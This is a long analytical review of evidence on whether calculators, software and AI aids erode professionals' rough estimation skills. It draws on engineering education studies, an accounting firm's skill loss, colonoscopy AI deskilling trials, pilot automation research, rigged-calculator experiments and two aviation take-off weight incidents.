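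The least encouraging evidence comes from university students. *The Aftermath of Calculator Use in College Classrooms*, from the University of Pittsburgh, describes interviews in which King and Robinson asked ten second-year engineering students questions about sine waves. More than half used a calculator to test values by trial and error and see which of four answers fitted. None of these students sketched the wave, even after working out a point or two, although a sketch would have shown roughly where the answer lay.

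King suspects that students use calculators to get around material they find difficult. This may well be true, but then weak understanding is as much a cause of calculator use as a result of it. One student explained that she couldn't remember the rules for sines and found the calculator easier. Without it she might have learned the rules or left the question blank, and we can't determine which from ten interviews.

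### What engineering students can estimate

The most direct measurements of rough estimation in engineering come from Linder's (1999) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Understanding estimation and its relation to engineering education*. Linder asked mechanical engineering students to estimate everyday physical quantities. *Estimation and Its Importance in Engineering Education* (Shakerin, 2005) lists these as the energy in a small battery, the drag on a bicyclist and the power output of a small motor. Linder also tested students from five other leading mechanical engineering programmes and, for comparison, practising engineers.

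None of these questions needs difficult arithmetic. For the battery, someone might remember that a small torch uses about 1 watt and runs for around three hours on one AA cell. A watt is one joule per second and three hours is about 10,000 seconds, so the battery holds roughly 10,000 joules. For the bicyclist, it helps to know that a fit rider can keep up about 200 watts, which gives a speed of about 9 metres per second on a flat road. Power is force multiplied by speed, and most of the rider's power goes into pushing through the air, so the drag is a little over 20 newtons, about the weight of two bags of sugar.

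Students had considerable difficulty with estimation questions, and even those in their final year struggled to apply basic engineering concepts to them. Kothiyal and colleagues (2016) report that, on two of Linder's tasks, practising engineers gave the right order of magnitude for quantities in their own field and were a few orders out for quantities outside it. Students were several orders of magnitude out in both cases.

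A student who estimated the drag three orders of magnitude too high would be saying that the air pushes on the bicyclist with a force equal to the weight of a large car. One who estimated the battery's energy three orders of magnitude too low would be saying that it runs flat after lifting a litre of water from the floor to a table. People who estimate this badly would suspect errors in most correct results if they checked a computer's output against their own estimates.

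Linder's findings point to a difficulty that comes before any calculation, so these students' use of calculators all through school may not explain it. He developed an assessment in which students match common engineering quantities with the correct units, to find out which concepts give them trouble. A student who is unsure whether energy is measured in joules or newtons can't use a reference value for it, however good his mental arithmetic. Linder also compared what engineers do when they estimate with what undergraduates do in their courses, and found little in common.

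Kothiyal (2019), in *A model to understand and scaffold novices in estimation problem solving*, studied the same difference by watching people work. The expert engineers built a simple model of the situation, largely by imagining the thing in operation, and then put numbers into it. The undergraduates searched for an equation that seemed to fit, spent their effort rearranging it, and had trouble connecting it to the real object. With a slide rule they would have had to place the decimal point themselves, but they would not have learned from it that drag rises with speed.

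Linder's practising engineers bear on the claim of decline because by 1999 they had all worked with pocket calculators available, some of them for more than 25 years, and they could still get the order of magnitude right in their own field. Decades of available calculators had not wiped out the skill. Some of the engineers had presumably trained with slide rules, though, so the result doesn't show that people can acquire the skill without one. They did worse outside their own field, which suggests that their ability to estimate comes largely from familiarity with particular machines and materials rather than from a general gift.

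Hanson found a similar gap on a multiple-choice test in structural engineering, where people had to pick the most reasonable answer and justify it. Practising engineers picked the most reasonable answer almost twice as often as students who had taken the traditional course. He had also interviewed 35 structural engineers at ten firms, with one to 55 years of experience and a median of eight. Together they recalled 71 occasions when someone discovered an error.

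Because Hanson began this work around the mid-2000s, at least half of the engineers he interviewed had probably started their careers in the 1990s or later, when analysis software was already common. If the engineers who took his test had similar careers, many learned to recognise a reasonable answer without working in an office that did everything by hand. This fits White's account of himself better than it fits Huston's theory, though the engineers who trained before software might have scored higher still.

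Linder's tasks are also harder than checking. A student estimating the energy in a battery from scratch has to supply the model and all the numbers, but she can reject an answer of 10 joules just by realising that a battery does more work than that. Students who estimate badly may do better at checking, which is the task that matters when a computer has already produced a figure. People may still not speak up about an absurd figure unless asked, and experiments with deliberately falsified calculators test this more directly.

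### Complaints since 1977

Structural engineers were already worried about graduates' understanding before most engineers had a computer on their desk. Brohn and Cowan (1977) gave several groups of civil engineering students two tests in which they had to sketch approximate bending moment diagrams for drawings of simple two-dimensional structures. A bending moment measures how strongly the loads tend to bend a beam at a given point, and the diagram shows how it varies along the beam.

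The test calls for no numbers, but it draws on the knowledge an engineer needs to check a computer analysis. Suppose a beam of length L carries a load of w on every metre. If its ends rest on supports that let them rotate, the bending moment is zero at the ends and greatest in the middle, where it is wL²/8. If solid walls hold the ends so that they can't rotate, the beam bends the opposite way near the walls. The moment is then wL²/12 at the walls and wL²/24 in the middle. An engineer who tells the program that the ends can rotate when they can't will therefore get three times the true moment in the middle and zero at the walls, where it should be greatest. Someone who can sketch the diagram will see at once that the shape is wrong.

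Brohn and Cowan concluded that the average student was less able than one should expect. It is hard to blame calculators for this. A student aged 20 when the paper came out was about 15 when the HP-35 pocket calculator went on sale, so most of those tested had learned arithmetic without a calculator. Universities did have computers by then, and courses may already have been shifting towards methods suited to them. But the paper recorded the students' poor understanding before most engineers could run an analysis program themselves.

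The paper also doesn't establish that earlier students were better. Brohn and Cowan compared the scores with what they thought a student should be able to do, which is a good reason to change the teaching but doesn't show a trend.

Brohn (1982) used a ten-year study of recently qualified graduates to argue for a new way of teaching structural analysis and design. In 1996 Brohn described a 20-item test used in a 15-year study, with graduates joining the engineering firm Ove Arup as the control group. Repeated testing is the right way to look for a change among graduates, provided that the questions and the sort of graduate taking them stay the same. It reveals little about mid-career engineers, and a study that began around 1972 has no group from well before the calculator.

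The complaint has changed little since then. In *Qualitative Analysis of Structures* (1991), an engineer recalls senior colleagues saying that young graduates had less and less appreciation of how structures behave. The engineer admits to having been sceptical at first, because some old engineers "have always bemoaned" the young. Thirty years later, in *Structural behaviour revisited*, Brohn (2021) still lamented graduates' understanding and called on universities to address it.

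These complaints could reflect either a decline lasting more than four decades or graduates who have always been weak at estimation. Even an honest and careful engineer would find it hard to tell which from experience, because the engineer gains a year of experience every year while the graduates are always about 22. The gap between them will seem to widen even if each year's graduates are as good as the last.

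### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a test of how well practising engineers estimated before they had calculators and analysis software. Later researchers could have repeated such a test on engineers of similar age and training. Huston's examination results, Nuttall's wind and earthquake trial and Linder's thesis all measure people who already had these tools. Johnson and May (2008), who surveyed the teaching of structural analysis in British universities and the skills employers wanted, called their report "a snapshot", and nearly all the evidence on engineers likewise describes a single point in time.

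A poor result in a single year could mean that people have lost the skill or never formed it, but they may also be doing about as well as their predecessors would have done. Differences between students and practising engineers in the same year, like the ones Linder and Hanson found, would appear if people simply learned to estimate at work, even if nobody's skill had declined.

Even falling scores would not show that software had made people worse at estimating, because the people taking the test may have changed. Suppose a university once admitted 100 engineering students a year, of whom 40 could estimate well, and now admits 300, of whom 60 can. The share who estimate well has fallen from 40% to 20%, even though their number has risen by half. A professor who complained that the average student had become worse at estimating would be right, but the cause would be the larger intake rather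 than software.

The evidence so far fits Solomon's view of students better than Huston's. Children with calculators have generally kept their arithmetic skills, and engineering students disappointed their examiners before calculators could have weakened their skills much. For practising engineers, there is too little evidence to favour either man. Those tested in 1999 did well in their own field, but we can't know whether their predecessors in 1965 would have done better, for example by getting within 20% where the 1999 group got within a factor of three.

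A university could fill part of the gap by giving its students Brohn and Cowan's tests, which need only pencil and paper, and comparing the results with those from 1977, after allowing for differences in admissions. To find out whether software caused any decline, researchers would also need to compare engineers of the same age and education at firms that do and don't require a hand estimate before anyone runs the program. Ideally they would assign the practice at random, since firms that require hand estimates may also hire people who are good at them.

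## What became of professionals' own skill after years with automated systems

Researchers can also learn about lost skills when professionals have to work without their usual software, such as when a firm withdraws an automated system or a hospital runs one only on some days. Such chances are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. The best-documented cases come from accounting, colonoscopy and airline flying. None of the researchers asked people to judge the size of a number, so their findings apply to rough estimation only as far as the tasks resemble it.

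### An accounting firm that switched its program off

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. They went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general and were surprised to find experienced accountants struggling with a task that a program had done for them until the year before.

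The task was fixed asset accounting, which means keeping track of what a client's buildings, vehicles and machines are worth as they age. Each year the accountant writes off part of the purchase price as depreciation. This amount can differ between the accounts and the tax return, and the accountant has to record the difference and carry it forward. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. In the accounts, the accountant spreads that cost evenly over ten years, but on the tax return he or she deducts 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, depreciation totals €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750 on the tax return, so the accountant should be carrying a difference of €23,750.

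From 2008 a specialised program, FAMSyst, did all this. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the program produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It could display the reasoning behind each figure, and it notified users of changes in the law and the reasons for them. Its makers also offered training. AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user", who took outside courses and taught the others what they had learned.

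In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting software with a single package, to reduce the number of separate systems. The new package had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later the tax agency and several clients asked why their balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't realised that FAMSyst had been doing it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's makers to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, recalled asking an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and being told that they came from the FAMSyst report.

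A rough estimate could have caught an error like this. In the example of the machine, an accountant who understands the rules expects a difference of somewhat more than €20,000 after two years, so a blank in its place would be a gross error. The arithmetic is easy, but the accountant has to know that there should be a difference at all. The people at AccComp no longer knew this, or had never known it, so being quick at rounding would not have helped them.

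Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" both for losing a skill and for failing to form one. Sue had been with the firm for 15 years and had done the work before FAMSyst arrived, so she had lost some of her skill. Amy and Mary joined the department at around the same time as the program. They were legally responsible for many clients' records and could handle standard cases, but they had never learned the finer points as Sue had, because the program handled those. Their case is closer to a failure to form the skill.

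### From trust to lost skill

To explain how this happened, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a diagram of feedback loops. It starts with a burdensome task. People can make it lighter by practising until they are quick, which takes years, or by handing it to a program, which brings relief at once. As the program keeps working, they rely on it more and become complacent. They then pay less attention to what the program does, to changes in the law and to the results, and their skill fades. Doing the task by hand would now be harder than it was at the start, which makes the program even more attractive.

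Amy often stopped listening during in-house training because the software already did what the trainer was explaining. When the tax office queried one of Mary's reports, she copied and pasted FAMSyst's suggested reply. One accountant described assessing the reports at "an approximate level only, and mainly just trusting that they will be correct".

A reasonableness check needs a figure that did not come from the program being checked. An accountant who sees that a total from FAMSyst is close to last year's, which FAMSyst also produced, is comparing two of the program's own figures. That comparison would reveal a sudden fault, but not a mistake the program had made every year.

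Management was caught in a similar loop. FAMSyst saved time and did no visible harm, so the firm saw little reason to insist that the accountants keep up their old knowledge. It encouraged them to attend outside training but didn't require it, and nobody assessed what they knew. John, the team leader, said that nobody recognised the danger at the time. Bainbridge had expected reliable systems to cause this kind of hidden loss.

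The order of events helps in choosing between the views of what automation does. In 2008 Sue was able to check FAMSyst's results, but she stopped because she trusted them. By 2015 she was no longer sure how to do the task. Whether a test found her skill unused or missing would therefore have depended on when she took it.

She and her colleagues did recover it. They opened old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had calculated depreciation. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp ran workshops where they solved example cases, had them write their own manuals, and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. But they had years of correct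 answers from the old program to learn from. A firm whose program had started making mistakes could not trust its old files in the same way.

The case has serious limits as evidence. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen of them worked at AccComp, and only four had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested the accountants in 2008 or in 2015, so the evidence of their decline depends on memory. The accountants also disliked the extra manual work and wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the task was. The length of exposure is uncertain too. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) wrote in an earlier report on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, that it had used the program for over a decade.

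The missing entries are stronger evidence than the recollections, because outsiders noticed them and consultants had to correct them. The accountants almost certainly couldn't do the whole task. But the researchers studied this case because they had come across a striking failure, so it can't show what share of firms have lost skills in this way.

### Auditors and the software that guides them

Auditors check accounts that other people have prepared, so much of their work is judging whether figures are plausible. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms reports €9 million in room sales for the year. If it charges about €100 a night and fills 70% of its rooms, it should take about €2.5 million, so the auditor will ask what explains the difference. Many audit firms give their staff software that sets out the steps to take. Researchers call such software restrictive when users have to follow it.

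In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which describes what happens to people who use decision aids. As Seethamraju and Hecimovic summarise it in *AI Use in Auditing*, people rely on an aid more when the task is complex, when they know the aid well and when it works through a problem much as they would. They rely on it less when they are expert at the task. Reliance then leads to deskilling. Arnold and Sutton also argued that if everyone in a field uses the same aid for long enough, knowledge in the field will grow more slowly.

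In a 2008 paper, Dowling, Leech and Moroney studied what long-term users of audit support systems knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in a 2018 report, cite it among several papers suggesting that heavy reliance on decision aids can erode the skills of even very experienced auditors. They distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing what a write-off is for, from procedural knowledge, such as knowing how to make one, and cite evidence that long use of decision aids reduces both.

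Research on novices helps explain how this might happen. Seethamraju and Hecimovic report a 2011 finding by Seow that novices who had to explore on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's financial controls than those who relied on a system. Seow also found that users of restrictive software tended to leave things out. They may have been able to find the missing items, so the result doesn't show that they had lost a skill. But their omissions resemble the missing entries at AccComp, where people also overlooked something that no program had shown them.

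In a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, junior auditors who used restrictive software felt they were better auditors because the work went easily. People who overrate their skill in this way have little reason to practise without the software, or to worry that they couldn't do the work without it.

Other researchers have found no loss of skill, or a loss accompanied by a gain. The 2018 report mentions a study by Sayed in which company-wide planning software did not deskill employees. In another study, Orellana found that people's knowledge of the task fell while their knowledge of the system rose, and called this reskilling. That exchange may benefit an employer when the system is working normally. Someone who knows the system well may also know where it tends to go wrong, but will have less independent knowledge to check its results against.

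Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them partners, managers or specialists at audit firms, about newer AI tools. The firms generally kept these tools optional and limited them to narrow tasks, partly to avoid deskilling. One senior partner said auditors still needed to make judgments when using the tools. The interviews indicate what the firms intend, but the firms have an interest in sounding careful, and nobody tested whether their auditors could still work without the tools.

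### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists' performance is often measured by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

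*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors continued to do part of their work unaided. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

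The study measured how well doctors could spot small growths on a moving image, which did not require them to know roughly how large an answer should be. It could support the general idea that people perform worse unaided after using automation, but it is not direct evidence that they get worse at judging numbers.

Even as evidence about colonoscopy, the result is open to doubt, because other things changed besides the doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they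 had no record of why 37% of the patients had come or how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination and found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. If the AI was any help, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been working faster. In either case, lost skill would account for only part of the fall. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using it.

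*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also objects that the study's other measures showed no significant decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This seems too strong. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and the fall just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are usually larger, hardly changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. If the doctors did get worse, they may have been missing small growths while still seeing the obvious ones.

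Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades, especially as the doctors performed nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If the effect is real, a change in attention explains it better than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term process "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less whatever a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive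 conclusions.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was about the same as before it.

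Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the final period, one of them only 14.

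*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre through a longer period of AI use, three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve. They might have improved faster without it, since people usually get better over three years of practice. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team accepted that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and method to support firm conclusions.

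The evidence also doesn't show that trainees fail to form the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on measures of quality, but the study had only six doctors, so a single gifted trainee could have made the difference. Together, the later studies make lasting harm from colonoscopy AI look less likely than headlines about the Polish result suggested.

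### Pilots' hands and pilots' reasoning

Airline pilots have worked with automation far longer than endoscopists. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument reading and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to retain these abilities better.

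Keeping track of an aircraft's position is close to rough estimation. A pilot flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so ten minutes after passing a beacon the aircraft should be about 80 miles beyond it. Pilots who keep a running estimate will be suspicious if the map puts the aircraft 30 miles from the beacon, but those who have stopped estimating may believe the map, even if they fly just as smoothly.

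*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as the best-established model of what automation does to skills, in which manual control lasts and reasoning declines. But in their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills too. Casner's team also tested few pilots and had no record of how well they could reason about their position 20 years earlier, so some may never have been good at it.

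Broader research on forgetting is consistent with Casner's results. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 publications on how well people retain skills they have stopped using. The loss grew with time and averaged about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people did before the break. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks requiring accuracy than at those requiring speed.

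These averages probably overstate what happens to a working professional. Much of the research concerned people who had learned a task fairly recently and then stopped doing it completely. An engineer who has done hand calculations for 20 years has practised far more than someone who has completed a training course, and she keeps thinking about beams after she starts using software. The direction of the finding is more useful than its size, because it gives a reason to expect that mental skills, including estimation, will fade faster than manual ones if people stop using them.

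### Which parts of estimating are at risk

Automation probably affects rounding, reference values and the inclination to check unequally.

Rounding and multiplying are the skills least likely to disappear, because people also use them outside work, for example to split a bill or plan a journey. People may also remember reference values, as long as they still see the results. An engineer who reads hundreds of beam sizes a year from a screen still learns what size a beam usually is, even if she calculates none of them. This would fit Linder's finding that practising engineers could estimate quantities in their own field after decades with calculators.

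The accountants also lost their knowledge of what the calculation contained. They had seen FAMSyst's reports for years without learning that depreciation differences needed their own entry. An engineer who depends on software could similarly lose track of which loads a roof has to carry. She might immediately notice a beam ten times too heavy in an ordinary office building but miss that the program had left out the weight of the snow. She would also struggle with an unusual structure, because she would have no typical figure to remember and would have to build an estimate from the structure's parts.

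An engineer who learns reference values from a program also learns the program's mistakes. If the software has underestimated a load by half in every project she has seen, the halved figure will look normal to her and the correct one may look like an error. Silman's generation learned what sizes were normal from calculations they had done themselves. They made mistakes too, but different engineers would have made different ones, whereas everyone who uses the same program sees the same wrong number.

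The accountants clearly lost the inclination to check, and the Polish endoscopists may also have become less attentive. But by all accounts FAMSyst did its calculations correctly for as long as AccComp used it, so we can't tell from this case whether its users would have noticed an absurd figure.

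## Whether the skill is missing or unused when an absurd number is accepted

Researchers have tested whether people notice absurd answers by secretly setting calculators to give false ones. Accident investigators have questioned pilots who used a weight 100 tonnes too low in their takeoff calculations, and a doctor has interviewed a nurse who gave a teenager 39 pills at once. Someone could have caught each error, so we can ask whether these people lacked the knowledge to do so, failed to use it, or used it and believed the machine anyway.

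### Calculators set to give false answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates mathematics problems and an on-screen calculator, and the students thought they were trying out a tutoring program. On certain problems the calculator displayed a false answer, and it repeated that answer if a student retyped the calculation. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or ignored the display and entered the correct answer. At the end, the researchers asked for comments to see who would mention the calculator.

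Earlier research had found that students almost never make a rough estimate before calculating and rarely review the answer afterwards. So LaCour and colleagues expected students to notice an error only if the answer itself caught their attention.

In the first of three studies, 120 students used the false calculator, which added 15% to two of the answers. Few reacted, and only four mentioned the calculator at the end. But a rough estimate can hardly reveal a 15% error. Someone who rounds 6,766 ÷ 12 to 7,000 ÷ 12 expects a little under 600, which is close to both the true answer, 564, and the false one, 648.

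The second study, with 120 students at another university, is a better test of gross errors. The calculator now added 120% to the correct answer, more than doubling it. The researchers had first tried 30%, 60% and 90% on small groups, but none of these made people much more suspicious. They also included two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. The third study repeated the second with 122 new students, who could win a prize for doing well. The table shows, for each problem, how many of the students who used the calculator were suspicious of its answer.

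| Problem | True answer | Answer displayed | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
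| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Most students accepted 3.45 as the answer to 0.5 × 0.9, although half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9 and 3.45 is nearly eight times too large. When the researchers asked for comments, 39% of students in the second study and 44% in the third said they had suspected the calculator.

The subtraction drew press coverage because some students saw it as a question about their grandmother's age. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of students weren't suspicious when told that a woman born in 1945 was 114 in 1994. The researchers counted 39% in the second study and 45% in the third. The birth year must have been 1942, although the paper itself prints 1945 in one place. A woman born in 1942 would have been 52, and adding 120% to 52 gives 114, whereas a 1945 birth year would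 give 108.

The question about the grandmother's age provides the best evidence that students had knowledge they didn't use. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the first two problems as bare sums and which saw them as everyday questions, so both groups should have been about equally good at arithmetic. In the second study, the everyday wording raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold. Among students who saw bare sums, raising the error from 15% to 120% made no clear difference to suspicion. Many of the students who accepted 114 as the difference between two numbers would therefore probably have questioned it as someone's age.

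This doesn't prove that those students could estimate. In the everyday question, they could reject the answer without subtracting because they knew that people seldom live to 114. But a college student can surely work out that two years in the same century are less than 100 years apart.

Other results suggest that some students lacked the skill. The researchers gave everyone a 28-question test of numeracy, meaning how well people understand and use numbers. In the second study, each extra correct answer raised a student's odds of being suspicious by about 13%, so a student who got five more right than a classmate had almost twice the odds. About 15% of students across the studies didn't know how to work out 15% of 21. *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students* (Hanson and Hogan, 2000) reports that 77 students mostly made good estimates when adding and subtracting whole numbers but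 did badly when multiplying and dividing decimals. Students who accepted 114 therefore probably had the skill but didn't use it, while some who accepted 3.45 may never have had it.

The small prize made little difference. Twelve students from the top 15% would each win a $5 gift card, which is about 50 cents per participant. The students in this study scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the first two, and LaCour and colleagues took this as a sign that the prize had motivated them. However, most of the earlier students attended a different university, which could also explain the higher scores. With so small a prize, the study provides little evidence about how carefully people check when a mistake could get them fired or kill someone.

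In the first study, some students also had to wait four seconds for each answer, which gave them time to guess it. They were no more suspicious than the others, though a guess would rarely have exposed an error of 15%.

### Good estimators who believed the calculator

A student who noticed that 114 looked odd, assumed she had misunderstood the question and moved on would have counted as unsuspicious. An older experiment by Reys and colleagues (1980) suggests that this happens often. According to *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991), they wired a calculator to give wrong answers, then asked students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. These people usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong, though Craghead gives no figures for how often. Glasgow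 and Reys used the method again with college students in 1998. LaCour and colleagues cite their paper, along with a 1984 report by Reys and others, for tests of how far highly numerate people defer to a calculator.

Reys's participants had the skill and had just used it, making their estimate before they saw the machine's answer, as Silman recommends. They went wrong at the last step, deciding which of two conflicting numbers to believe.

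Their choice was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose someone's rough estimates are badly wrong once in 20 times, and her calculator's answers once in 1,000, mostly because she mistypes something. In 20,000 calculations, her estimate will be badly wrong about 1,000 times and the calculator's answer about 20 times. When the two disagree, the calculator will be right about 98% of the time. If she always trusts it, she will nearly always be right, but she will accept all 20 gross errors.

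She could avoid most of them by retyping the sum whenever the two disagree, which takes a few seconds. In these experiments, though, retyping gave the same false answer, so the students would have needed enough confidence to reject the calculator's answer or work out the sum on paper.

### Melbourne, 2009

Before an airliner takes off, its pilots enter its weight into a program, often on a laptop. The program calculates how much engine thrust they need, how far to extend the flaps (panels on the wings that add lift at low speed) and how fast the aircraft should be going when they raise its nose. If the weight they enter is much too low, the calculated thrust and speed will be too low as well.

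On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes but typed 262.9. The tail hit the runway when he raised the nose. The captain called for full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground just past the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennae before it climbed away. The crew circled to jettison fuel and then landed safely.

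The crew had several chances to catch the error, because the aircraft's flight computer held the correct weight. The two pilots should have compared that weight aloud with the one in the laptop, but they skipped this step while people were coming and going in the cockpit. Later the first officer read 361.9 tonnes from the flight computer, then read out the laptop's figure, which he had copied onto the flight plan, as 326.9 and immediately changed it to 362.9. He noticed that something was wrong but thought he had made a slip in copying, so he corrected the flight plan and left the error in the laptop.

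The last check compared two values of a speed that depends mainly on the aircraft's weight. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop 225. They should have been within 2 knots of each other, but the captain accepted them. The ATSB suggests he may have missed the difference because both numbers ended in 5. The crew weren't short of time, and the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

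Nobody on board seems to have thought that 262.9 tonnes was too light. According to the ATSB, this was because the pilots' take-off weights and speeds varied so widely in normal work that no value looked wrong by itself. The airline trained its pilots to fly several types of Airbus, some much lighter than others, so a weight that was absurd for this flight could have been ordinary on another. Pilots in this position may be good at estimating and still have no useful reference value.

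That can't be the whole explanation, because the first officer had worked out the right weight just before he typed the wrong one. He only had to compare 262.9 with the number he had meant to enter. He told investigators that most weight errors he had come across were small, caused by late changes to the load or fuel, so he normally looked at the right-hand digits. This error was on the left. He had also learned to fly using imperial units and still didn't have the same feel for metric figures.

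The captain said that in his experience the laptop's figures were "always right", and both pilots believed that another crew member would catch any mistake one of them made with the laptop.

### Paris, 2015

Pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 freighter made almost the same error in 2015, but theirs began in mental arithmetic. *Serious incident on 22 May 2015 at Paris* (2019), a report by the French air accident investigation agency, BEA, describes the mistake. The co-pilot had to add 107.3 tonnes of fuel to the loaded aircraft's weight without fuel, 235.7 tonnes. He got 243 tonnes instead of 343 and entered the wrong figure in his performance program. A rough estimate would have exposed the mistake, because a number over 200 plus a number over 100 must come to more than 300.

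The captain did a different sum and correctly got 343, but he too typed 243. He may have heard the co-pilot say it. The investigators couldn't find out, because the cockpit recorder kept only two hours and the flight to Mexico City lasted much longer. The results of the pilots' separate calculations agreed when they compared them.

Later the co-pilot added up the final weights on paper. He dropped the same hundred and got 241.5 tonnes, which he called consistent with the 243 in his program. BEA suggests that he repeated the mistake because he expected an answer near 243. In Zbrodoff and Logan's experiment, too, people added less accurately when they had a false total in front of them.

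The crew knew the aircraft was heavy. Its true weight was close to the day's maximum of 347.4 tonnes, and the co-pilot said "we are heavy" in his briefing before take-off. One of the two relief pilots had worked out a weight of 340 tonnes and handed his flight plan to the co-pilot.

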